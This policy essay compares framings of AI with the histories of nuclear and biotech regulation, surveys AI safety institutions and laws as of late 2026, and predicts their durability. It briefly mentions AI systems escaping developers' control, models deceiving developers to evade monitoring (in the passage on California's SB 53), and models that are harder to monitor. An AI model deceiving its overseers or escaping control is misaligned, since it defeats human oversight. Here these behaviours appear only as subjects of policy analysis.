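Many Americans distrust both companies and the government to handle AI well. In a Pew survey from August 2024, 59 percent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Yet 58 percent worried that regulation would not go far enough, while 21 percent worried that it would go too far. Like many Americans after Three Mile Island, they seem to want stricter oversight but doubt that the government can provide it.

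### Which descriptions are gaining ground

No study has counted all six descriptions up to late 2026, so the best evidence of recent change comes from political events. The local-burden description seems to be growing fastest. It has spread from planning disputes to Congress, and Morris (2026), in *VET*, treats opposition to data centres as a distinctive feature of the American debate. Supporters of the race description have begun to respond. According to Transformer, the head of the Meta-funded campaign group American Edge Project said Chinese propaganda was encouraging Americans to stop building data centres.

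Warnings about losing control of AI have also become more prominent. In September 2026, *The New York Times* reported growing fears of an AI catastrophe, and President Trump played down calls for a slowdown. Trump still prefers to describe AI as a race, and declared that month, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

It is harder to tell whether more people now describe AI as a product, an ordinary technology or a danger like nuclear weapons. Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* compares lists of metaphors from 2024 and 2025 and reports a general shift from wonder to criticism, with distorting mirrors and snake oil replacing oracles and assistants. But the earlier list came from public discussion and the later one mainly from academic papers, so some of the change may only show that academics are more critical.

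## AI safety institutions so far and the arguments that produced them

Since 2023, governments have created several institutions and laws to make AI safer. Their supporters gave different reasons, which partly explain what each one can do. The table shows their status in early December 2026 and the recent local votes on data centres.

| Institution or rule | Main argument for it | Strongest power | Status |
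|---|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute (2023) | Unexpected dangers from advanced AI, later national security | Testing models if companies agree | Testing the newest models |
| American institute, now called CAISSI (2023) | Safety, later innovation and national security | Testing models if companies agree | No permanent head, no longer publishing reports |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Unsafe products and threats to rights | Taking systems and models off the market | Partly in force, with some rules postponed |
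| California's SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | Fines for failing to disclose | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Catastrophic risk | Fines for failing to disclose | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | Catastrophic risk, independent checks | Compulsory yearly audits | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Local votes on data centres (2026) | Electricity bills, water, pollution | Restricting construction | Voters opposed data centres in nearly every vote |

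None of these institutions has yet shown that it can last without public attention, because attention to AI has kept growing. The two institutes have at least survived a change of the party in power.

### From safety to security in Britain

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. ChatGPT had appeared a year earlier, prominent researchers had warned of catastrophe, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, but no accident had prompted the launch. In the founding document, ministers tasked the institute with minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI and said that it was not a regulator.

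Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and to leave out bias and free speech. But it kept studying how people could lose control of AI. In December 2026 it reported in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

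The security argument has also helped attract money. In October 2026 the government listed £621 million for AI programmes, including £415 million for security, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That money is separate from the institute's own budget. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory, which could make the government more dependent on companies it may need to regulate.

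The institute still relies on companies for access to their models. Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) describes it as following a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. Ministers are considering how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and whether a cybersecurity bill should cover loss of control (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). When announcing this work, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," but the institute cannot enforce that advice.

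### An American institute with three names

President Joe Biden issued an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in October 2023. It used a defence law from the Korean War to make developers of the most powerful models share their safety test results with the government. Days later, his administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

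Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the institute stayed open. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

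Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name, while Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

At first the evidence favoured MacKenzie. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the renamed centre had found security flaws in its ChatGPT agent and that it had fixed them within one business day. The British institute's tests of safeguards against biological misuse had also led to fixes. Both institutes met the information test for a safety-relevant institution, since their findings changed what a developer did.

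The American centre has since weakened. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April and the next resigned after a few months. The centre stopped publishing its assessments, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Some hope that being closer to the president will bring more money, while critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that companies dislike.

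In September 2026 Trump went further and ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", after 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes in a poll on his social media account favoured the term. The legal definition stayed the same, although Trump asked his science adviser to draft a new one for Congress within 60 days (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but neither change gave it more authority over developers. A new legal definition could matter more, as the European definition of a genetically modified organism did.

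### Why an "FDA for AI" became a voluntary scheme

In spring 2026 some officials compared their plans for testing AI to the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. But a draft order from May already ruled out compulsory approval, according to Tech Policy Press. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed the ceremony. Fortune (2026) reports that he feared such a policy could weaken America's advantage. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology executives and his former AI adviser David Sacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

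*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the order the president signed on 2 June, is based on security concerns. Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in its section on these models authorises compulsory licensing.

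Trump's executive order on government review of AI models was the first of his AI orders to give the government a role in assessing the security capabilities of advanced systems, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026). It may have changed little in practice because, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the testing centre examine their models before release. The White House completed the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)).

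Later that month, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked companies to carry out "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary agreement. ABC News reports that his administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply.

### Europe's law on AI products

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. The Commission modelled its structure on EU laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A company that sells software for choosing job applicants, for example, has to assess its risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and show that the software meets the rules before selling it. Authorities can order a dangerous system off the market.

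Product-safety rules work best for a system with a definite purpose. A chatbot has many uses, from writing poetry to helping plan a cyberattack, so after ChatGPT's release European legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models. They presumed that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations posed a "systemic risk", and required its developer to test it and report serious incidents. Much like the EU's rules on modified crops, this threshold classifies a product by how it was made.

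According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, Maas has warned that treating AI as a product can hide dangers during development and threats to rights that don't look like consumer harms. The EU structured its law around the description of AI as a product, but dealt with part of this problem by adding duties for model developers and protections for fundamental rights.

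The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and European leaders were worried about competitiveness. Most of these rules will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

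The delay did not cover the main duties for developers of the most capable models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. This is the strongest legal safety power in the table, but its value depends on whether the Commission is willing to use it against a large foreign company.

### American state laws

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill that would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. In September 2025, he signed a less strict bill, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers.

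SB 53 reflects warnings about losing control of AI. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, and developers must report certain cases in which a model deceives them to escape monitoring. A law that regulated AI only as an ordinary product would probably not mention either.

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue, so bad publicity may deter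 these companies more than the fine does.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state (Morrison Foerster, July 2026, "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI"). Audits could reveal that a company isn't following its published plan, but their value will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors. Safety claims about AI still rely on tests by developers or by outside firms they have selected, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The federation proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

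None of the three states requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Their laws can reduce risk mainly by producing information that leads companies to change their behavior. California's law had been in force for less than a year by December 2026.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that America would lose to China without it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to Pillsbury (2026). In June 2026 members of both parties released a draft bill that would create federal rules and temporarily override some state laws.

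Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, October 2026, "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash"). A model could therefore go on sale while officials were still gathering evidence that it was dangerous, whereas a nuclear company has to satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it can operate a reactor. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company admitted that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

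Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Democrats take the majority in January, and the technology industry group Chamber of Progress wants the new Congress to set safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Federal standards could give regulators stronger powers than the states have, or replace the state laws with something weaker.

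### Local votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states voted on 41 local data-centre measures, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, November 2026, "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure"). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution (Capital B, November 2026, "Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects").

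These are some of the clearest cases in which a description of AI led to binding rules. People objected to the burden that data centres put on their community, and the measures restrict data centres. The measures will only indirectly affect the dangers that the two institutes study. The complaints about water and noise are the same whether a data centre trains a dangerous model or processes hospital records. A company that is denied permission in one town can also build in another, or rent computers abroad.

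If enough communities refuse data centers, a shortage of computing power could slow advanced AI development. That would also slow useful work, and companies might save money by cutting back on safety tests. Local opposition to reactors was more closely connected to safety, because the Shoreham reactor closed after a dispute over whether residents could evacuate in an accident.

### Does talk of a race weaken regulation?

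In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that governments use the race with China as a reason to give up safety rules. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says that it makes sense only if three assumptions are true:

- Faster development gives a country a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow developers down a lot.
- The extra speed adds more to national security than the missing rules take away.

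Abiri rejects all three. On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. More recently, Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) put the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best public American ones. On the second, Abiri reports that companies find clear rules helpful, though he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. On the third, he argues that weaker rules make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier for everyone, including a country's enemies.

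This argument is weakest if AI can greatly speed up its own development, because a country three months ahead might then gain an advantage that its rivals never overcome. Abiri answers that a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it cannot control. So the disagreement depends on how quickly AI could improve itself and how likely the leading country is to lose control of it.

Recent American policy gives Abiri some support. Supporters of the ten-year ban on state laws cited the race, and Trump postponed his testing order for a similar reason. But the Senate's vote shows that the argument doesn't always succeed. Companies also had a financial interest in lighter rules, so talk of a race may have been used to justify decisions they would have sought anyway.

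The race can also be an argument for a stronger institution. When Lutnick renamed the American institute, an industry group urged the Trump administration to work with Congress to make sure the institute and NIST had the resources to help America "win the global AI race", according to CIO Dive. The United States also limits exports of advanced chips to China, but those limits do little to make American developers more careful.

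Security arguments have a better record of sustaining institutions. Both institutes survived under governments that preferred to talk about security, and Trump's June order gave security agencies a new role in testing. Comparing the internet to a battlefield had a similar effect. According to The Regulatory Review, Maas argues that the word "cyberspace" helped justify military involvement in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command.

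These cases suggest that governments test models because they fear what AI could do, but keep the tests voluntary partly because they fear falling behind. This is consistent with Abiri's view that national security requires stronger regulation. Security arguments also make secrecy easier to defend. The American government classifies its cyber tests, and its testing centre no longer publishes assessments. Congress responded to similar secrecy at the Atomic Energy Commission by requiring the commission's safety advisers to publish their findings.

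### Why there is no IAEA for AI

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, which could inspect the most powerful projects, require audits and limit the computing power they used. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea of such an agency the following month. But a UN advisory body did not recommend creating one in its 2024 report. In 2025 the General Assembly instead created a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue, neither of which can inspect developers.

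One obstacle to an international agency is political. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. An agency could do little without the United States, which has most of the leading developers. Any agreement would also raise the problem of who accepts limits first, which defeated the Baruch Plan.

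Countries accepted IAEA inspections partly in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. An international AI body would find it harder to offer a similar exchange, because companies already sell AI almost everywhere. It might offer access to advanced chips or the most capable models, but only if the countries and companies that control them agreed to share.

Checking compliance would be harder as well. Inspectors can weigh uranium and put seals on containers, but anyone with access to a trained model can copy it in secret. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, because few companies can make them and running them in large numbers takes a lot of electricity. Inspectors could not tell from a count of chips what a company was using them for, so they would also need access to records or monitoring equipment inside data centres.

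Britain's latest proposal is more modest. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026, "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI"). The proposal is based on the fear of losing control of AI, but so far it includes no inspectorate.

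Burnham also indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September ("Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation", Business Quarter, December 2026). If the negotiations take years, the British institute could go that long without legal power to inspect a model or delay its release.

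## Which framings of AI are likely to produce lasting safety institutions

The history of nuclear power and biotechnology can support a forecast about AI if the forecast is specific enough to be proven wrong. The table lists scores for ten institutions from that history, as of December 2026.

| Institution | Founding description | Trigger | Power to stop activity | Separate from promotion | Years |
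|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC (1946–1975) | Military secret, later the peaceful atom | Control of the army's bomb project | Yes | No | 28 |
| IAEA (1957) | Peaceful atom | Spread of nuclear technology | No | No | 69 |
| Price-Anderson Act (1957) | Business risk for a new industry | Insurers would not cover reactors | No | No | 69 |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1957) | Independent safety advice | A safety report the AEC withheld | No | Partly | 69 |
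| NRC (1975) | Public accountability | The AEC's double role, the oil embargo | Yes | Yes, but weaker since 2025 | 51 |
| INPO (1979) | Self-policing by industry | Three Mile Island | No | No | 47 |
| NIH committee (1974–2019) | Organisms to keep inside the laboratory | Scientists' own pause | Yes, for NIH-funded work until 1997 | No | 44 |
| US biotechnology framework (1986) | Ordinary product | Companies ready to sell | Partly | Partly | 40 |
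| EU release rules (1990) | Something new in nature | Differing national laws | Yes | Mostly | 36 |
| UK Food Standards Agency (2000) | Consumer protection | Mad cow disease | Yes | Yes | 26 |

The table leaves out proposals that led nowhere, such as Baruch's international authority, so it can't show how often a description fails. It also has only ten cases, and they aren't independent, since the NRC took over its task and much of its staff from the AEC.

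### Patterns and exceptions

Regulators that also promote an industry tend to lose public trust. This happened to the AEC and the British agriculture ministry, and in both cases the government moved safety regulation to a separate body. The main exception is the IAEA, which has promoted nuclear technology since 1957 while also inspecting it. Countries accepted its inspectors partly to get help with reactors, so promotion may have made inspection possible. A national regulator has less need for such a bargain, because companies have to obey it.

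A narrow technical definition can be quick to enact, but it leaves other disputes for later. NIH treated recombinant DNA research as a containment problem and issued its guidelines sixteen months after Asilomar, but this approach did not satisfy everyone who lived near the laboratories. *Narratives for Nanotech* (Toumey 2005) describes how the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, attacked Harvard scientists in 1976 for using residents' taxes on research that residents could not question. The city temporarily banned recombinant DNA work, and by 1981 six American cities had their own rules. Technical rules can also be slow to enact. USDA's revision of its plant-pest rules took sixteen years and then failed in court.

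A rule that applies automatically to certain products or activities can outlast the public mood that produced it. Bosso (2016), in *Settling into the midstream?*, points out that Congress passed the main American environmental laws between 1969 and 1976. Enthusiasm for such laws had faded by the end of the decade, but most of those passed still governed new materials forty years later. By contrast, Sweden's decision to close its reactors by 2010 did not last. A distant deadline may be easier to abandon than a rule that takes effect with each new application, because the deadline gives opponents years to organise.

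An institution's survival is poor evidence that it improves safety. All four institutions in the table that had no power to stop work still exist, and the two that closed both had that power. An institution that can't stop anyone probably makes fewer enemies, though there are too few cases to be sure. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 is a similar case. It exempted about 62,000 chemicals already in use, and Bosso reports that the EPA had not tried to use it to remove a substance from sale since losing in court in 1991. The NRC is an exception, because it has lasted more than fifty years and has shut down several reactors.

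Short-lived measures can also matter. The scientists' pause on recombinant DNA research lasted about seven months, and *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) reports that all university and industry laboratories observed it. But stopping an activity may not make people safer. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors led to 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

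Only INPO and the Food Standards Agency began as responses to a disaster, so governments seem able to write the first rules for a technology without one. Bosso argues that fundamental reform of established American regulation is unlikely without a perceived crisis. If both points hold, rules for AI are easier to shape now than they will be later, and mistakes in them could last for decades.

### A failed prediction about nanotechnology

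Nanotechnology uses materials less than about 100 billionths of a metre across. In the early 2000s many researchers expected it to provoke the same opposition as genetically modified food. Bosso reviewed nearly 90 papers on its governance and found that the earliest ones repeatedly used this "GMO analogy". Pincock reports in *Avoiding a nanotech backlash* that the British think tank Demos warned in September 2004 that companies had not learned the lessons of genetically modified crops. The campaign group ETC had already called for a moratorium on commercial development of nanotechnology.

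The American government took such warnings seriously. A 2003 law set aside money for studying public attitudes and educating people about nanotechnology. Federal spending on research into its health and environmental risks rose from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010, when the total nanotechnology research budget was $1.7 billion.

No comparable backlash followed. In 2010 a series of investigative articles claimed that nanoparticles could cause disease and that no federal agency was in charge, but the public took little notice. FoodNavigator's *GM a “cautionary tale” for nanotechnology* (2012) still carried a warning that nano foods could face the "exact same consumer rejection as GM food". By then many scholars had turned to voluntary codes and industry standards. American regulators mostly relied on existing laws, so a nanomaterial that killed microbes, for example, counted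 as a pesticide.

The warnings may have prevented a backlash by prompting governments and companies to act. A simpler explanation is that people had little to refuse, because nanomaterials went into sunscreen, electronics and many other goods, and no single product or company represented them all. Ronald Sandler and William Kay argued in 2006 that the comparison with genetically modified food overstated the likelihood of a backlash, according to the Foresight Institute's *Nanotech issues not like GMO controversy*.

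Toumey had explained in 2005 why general lessons from past technologies make poor forecasts. Many of them come in pairs that cancel out. The press usually welcomes a new technology, for example, but it also often turns against one that disappoints. Toumey instead named three conditions under which nanotechnology could meet the hostility that recombinant DNA met in Cambridge:

- Extravagant promises frighten people as much as they excite them.
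- A small group controls a technology that changes many lives.
- Developers ignore or hide risks to the public.

Toumey thought nanotechnology already met the first two conditions but could not yet tell whether it met the third. No major scandal followed, so his conditional forecast held up better than the simple prediction of a backlash, though it was also harder to refute.

AI clearly meets the first two conditions, and lawsuits over chatbots have given critics a case for the third. Unlike nanotechnology, it also has famous companies and large buildings that people can oppose. The history of genetically modified food may therefore be a better guide to AI than it was to nanotechnology.

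Nanotechnology fits well with the pattern of old laws outlasting the mood that produced them. This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because a fitting pattern is easier to find once the outcome is known.

### Where AI differs

AI develops faster than governments usually write rules. ChatGPT, for example, appeared while European legislators were still working on the AI Act. Keeping a legal definition for decades is less useful if it stops fitting the technology after three years.

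Private companies also own most AI technology. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) contrasts this with early nuclear technology, which governments paid for and controlled. The AEC owned the fuel that every American reactor needed, whereas the British and American testing institutes have to ask companies for access to their models.

More than a billion people use AI directly, while hardly anyone outside the industry ever operated a reactor. Users can notice harm and sue, which favours stronger rules. But many would object to a rule that took away a tool they rely on, so public opinion could protect the industry as well as threaten it.

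AI has few physical bottlenecks besides chips and electricity. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that nuclear technology has no equivalent to releasing a trained model. Controls on chips could slow the training of a dangerous model but would do much less once people had copied it.

Rivalry between states may also be harder to contain with AI than with nuclear weapons. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. But other differences favour cooperation. The great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and their interests conflict less completely.

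### Lessons from Baruch and Asilomar

Zaidi and Dafoe studied attempts between 1944 and 1951 to control nuclear technology. They found that radical proposals can win official support when a technology seems dangerous enough, but that this support may not last. American leaders seriously discussed giving up their nuclear monopoly, although many wanted to do so only on terms that required no sacrifice.

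The order of the steps was one obstacle. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, after which the United States could still have withdrawn. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets would have to show their only two cards before the United States decided whether to play. Inspection was another obstacle, because checks thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed, so better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. They warn that this is a single episode and that its decisions are therefore more instructive than its outcome.

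Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and differ on how much of it applies. On the optimistic side, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which Hatz's review did not cover, treats the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz discusses, reply that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

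Many critics say AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because it shows what will not work and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a good defence of using the analogy to generate ideas, but a weaker one of using it to make forecasts, since almost any result would count as a lesson.

Vermeer argues that nuclear-style control might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, while the governance of genetic engineering is a better model for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain. Vermeer is more wary of copying American policy on encryption. Export limits, which officials justified by national security, hurt American software companies and led engineers to include weak "export-grade" options in their products, which caused security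 problems decades later.

Asilomar divides opinion more sharply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a study by Katja Grace on whether the meeting deserved its reputation and what it could teach about AI (MIRI's *New report* (2015)). Vermeer considers the meeting a success, but notes that similar norms did not stop a Chinese scientist from announcing the first gene-edited babies in 2018.

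Critics object that scientists made the decisions. Stilgoe, in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, points out that the researchers set the agenda for rules that would bind them. Senator Edward Kennedy said in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private". *Taking responsibility* argues that the scientists' approach won acceptance at first but eventually produced "reactive distrust". The dispute in Cambridge supports the critics, since it began within about a year of Asilomar. It is harder to blame Asilomar for distrust in the 1990s, when mad cow disease and unlabelled soya gave people more direct reasons to doubt experts.

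### Six predictions

Each prediction below applies only where governments or voters act mainly on the description in question. The percentages are judgements, not calculations from the first table.

| Description of AI | Prediction for the end of 2030 | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race between nations | The American testing centre or a successor still exists, but no federal agency can delay a model's release | 70% | Congress gives an agency that power, or the centre closes without a successor |
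| Danger like nuclear weapons | No international body inspects AI developers in both the United States and China | 85% | International inspectors work in both countries |
| Product to be tested | The European Commission has used its powers to make a developer change, restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model | 65% | The EU repeals those powers or never uses them |
| Ordinary technology | Existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields, and no new body can stop a model's development | 80% | A government that describes AI this way creates such a body |
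| Possible loss of control | The United States or Britain has let a regulator hold back a model until its developer shows it can control it | 60% | Both still rely on disclosure and voluntary tests |
| Burden on local communities | Most of the limits that voters approved in 2026 remain, and none depends on how safe a model is | 80% | Voters or courts remove most of them, or a permit requires safety tests of models |

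A government that wants to win **a race** has a reason to pay for testing, but a regulator that can delay a release looks like a handicap. Testing may not reduce the danger either. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Politicians might still support a regulator with the power to delay releases if they come to see safety as part of winning. Rendall and colleagues give them a reason to see it that way, which is that a country could build superintelligence first and still lose control of it.

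The comparison with **nuclear weapons** is more likely to strengthen national security agencies than to create an international inspectorate. Inspecting a data centre could expose commercial and military secrets, much the same problem Baruch faced. Countries may also form rival groups. In July 2026 Xi Jinping opened an AI conference in Shanghai that included a meeting on AI governance with dozens of countries, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. The outlook could be better after 2030. In a 2023 study cited by Hatz, Baker argues that checking compliance could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear weapons if countries focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

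**Product** rules have a good record of lasting, and officials can apply them to one case at a time. The EU's definition of a modified organism has lasted through 36 years of argument, and the AI Act applies automatically to certain systems. But the Commission may avoid confronting a large American company, and the EU has already postponed part of the Act. Product rules also usually apply when a company puts something on the market, so they could miss a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally.

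If governments treat AI as an ordinary technology, they will probably divide its regulation among existing agencies, as the United States did with biotechnology in 1986. Such an arrangement can last for decades. It may be adequate if AI changes society slowly, but no agency would be responsible for noticing that a model was escaping human control.

Warnings about **losing control** make the strongest case for a power to block a model's release. They may also change how governments see their own interests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to show when a country would gain by pausing work on superintelligence.

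A simplified example shows the idea. Suppose two equally capable countries have each other's promise to pause until superintelligence is safe. If both keep it, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely. A country that secretly races is certain to win, but runs a 15 percent risk of disaster, the figure that Roussel and colleagues assume. Count a safe win as 1, a safe loss as 0 and the cost of disaster as C:

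value of racing = 0.85 − (0.15 × C)

value of pausing = 0.5

Pausing is better if C is more than about 2.3, meaning the government considers a disaster more than 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. Warnings about losing control raise C, while talk of a race lowers it by making winning seem more valuable.

Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions of the danger are rising, and cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban and employs two of the researchers, although they report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. Their model depends on what governments think, which polls of the public don't measure. Even two governments that preferred a pause could race if neither could check on the other. A regulator with power over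 individual AI models is therefore more likely by 2030 than a joint moratorium.

When data centres are framed as **a local burden**, limits on them have a clear legal trigger, the building permit, and neighbours have a lasting reason to defend them. These limits could become relevant to safety if legislators made permits depend on which models companies train there. The NRC's evacuation rule similarly linked local consent to reactor safety, but complaints about noise or electricity bills don't naturally lead to such a rule.

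A prediction can be scored only if its conditions hold. If the conditions hold for all six, the percentages imply four or five correct predictions. Two or fewer correct would be good evidence that the reasoning was wrong.

### Do framings only follow interests?

Descriptions of AI can help forecast how it will be governed, even if companies and politicians just choose whichever description suits them. If companies that want voluntary rules usually talk about a race, then talk of a race is a reason to expect voluntary rules. This is a bigger problem for campaigners, who would achieve nothing by changing the description if interests alone decided the outcome.

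Laws can also change companies' interests. When Democrats in Congress tried to update the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2009 and 2010, they had some support from global chemical companies such as DuPont, but smaller companies opposed them. Bosso notes that the global companies already had to comply with REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which reflects the precautionary principle. This probably gave them a reason to accept stricter American rules. AI developers that already meet the EU's requirements could come to support similar American ones for the same reason.

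The prediction about a race is a poor test of the sceptic's view, because many companies that talk about a race would also prefer voluntary testing. Local limits on data centres are a better test. The industry has money, lawyers and a strong interest in removing these limits, so if most are still in force in 2030, its interests will not have been enough to decide the outcome.
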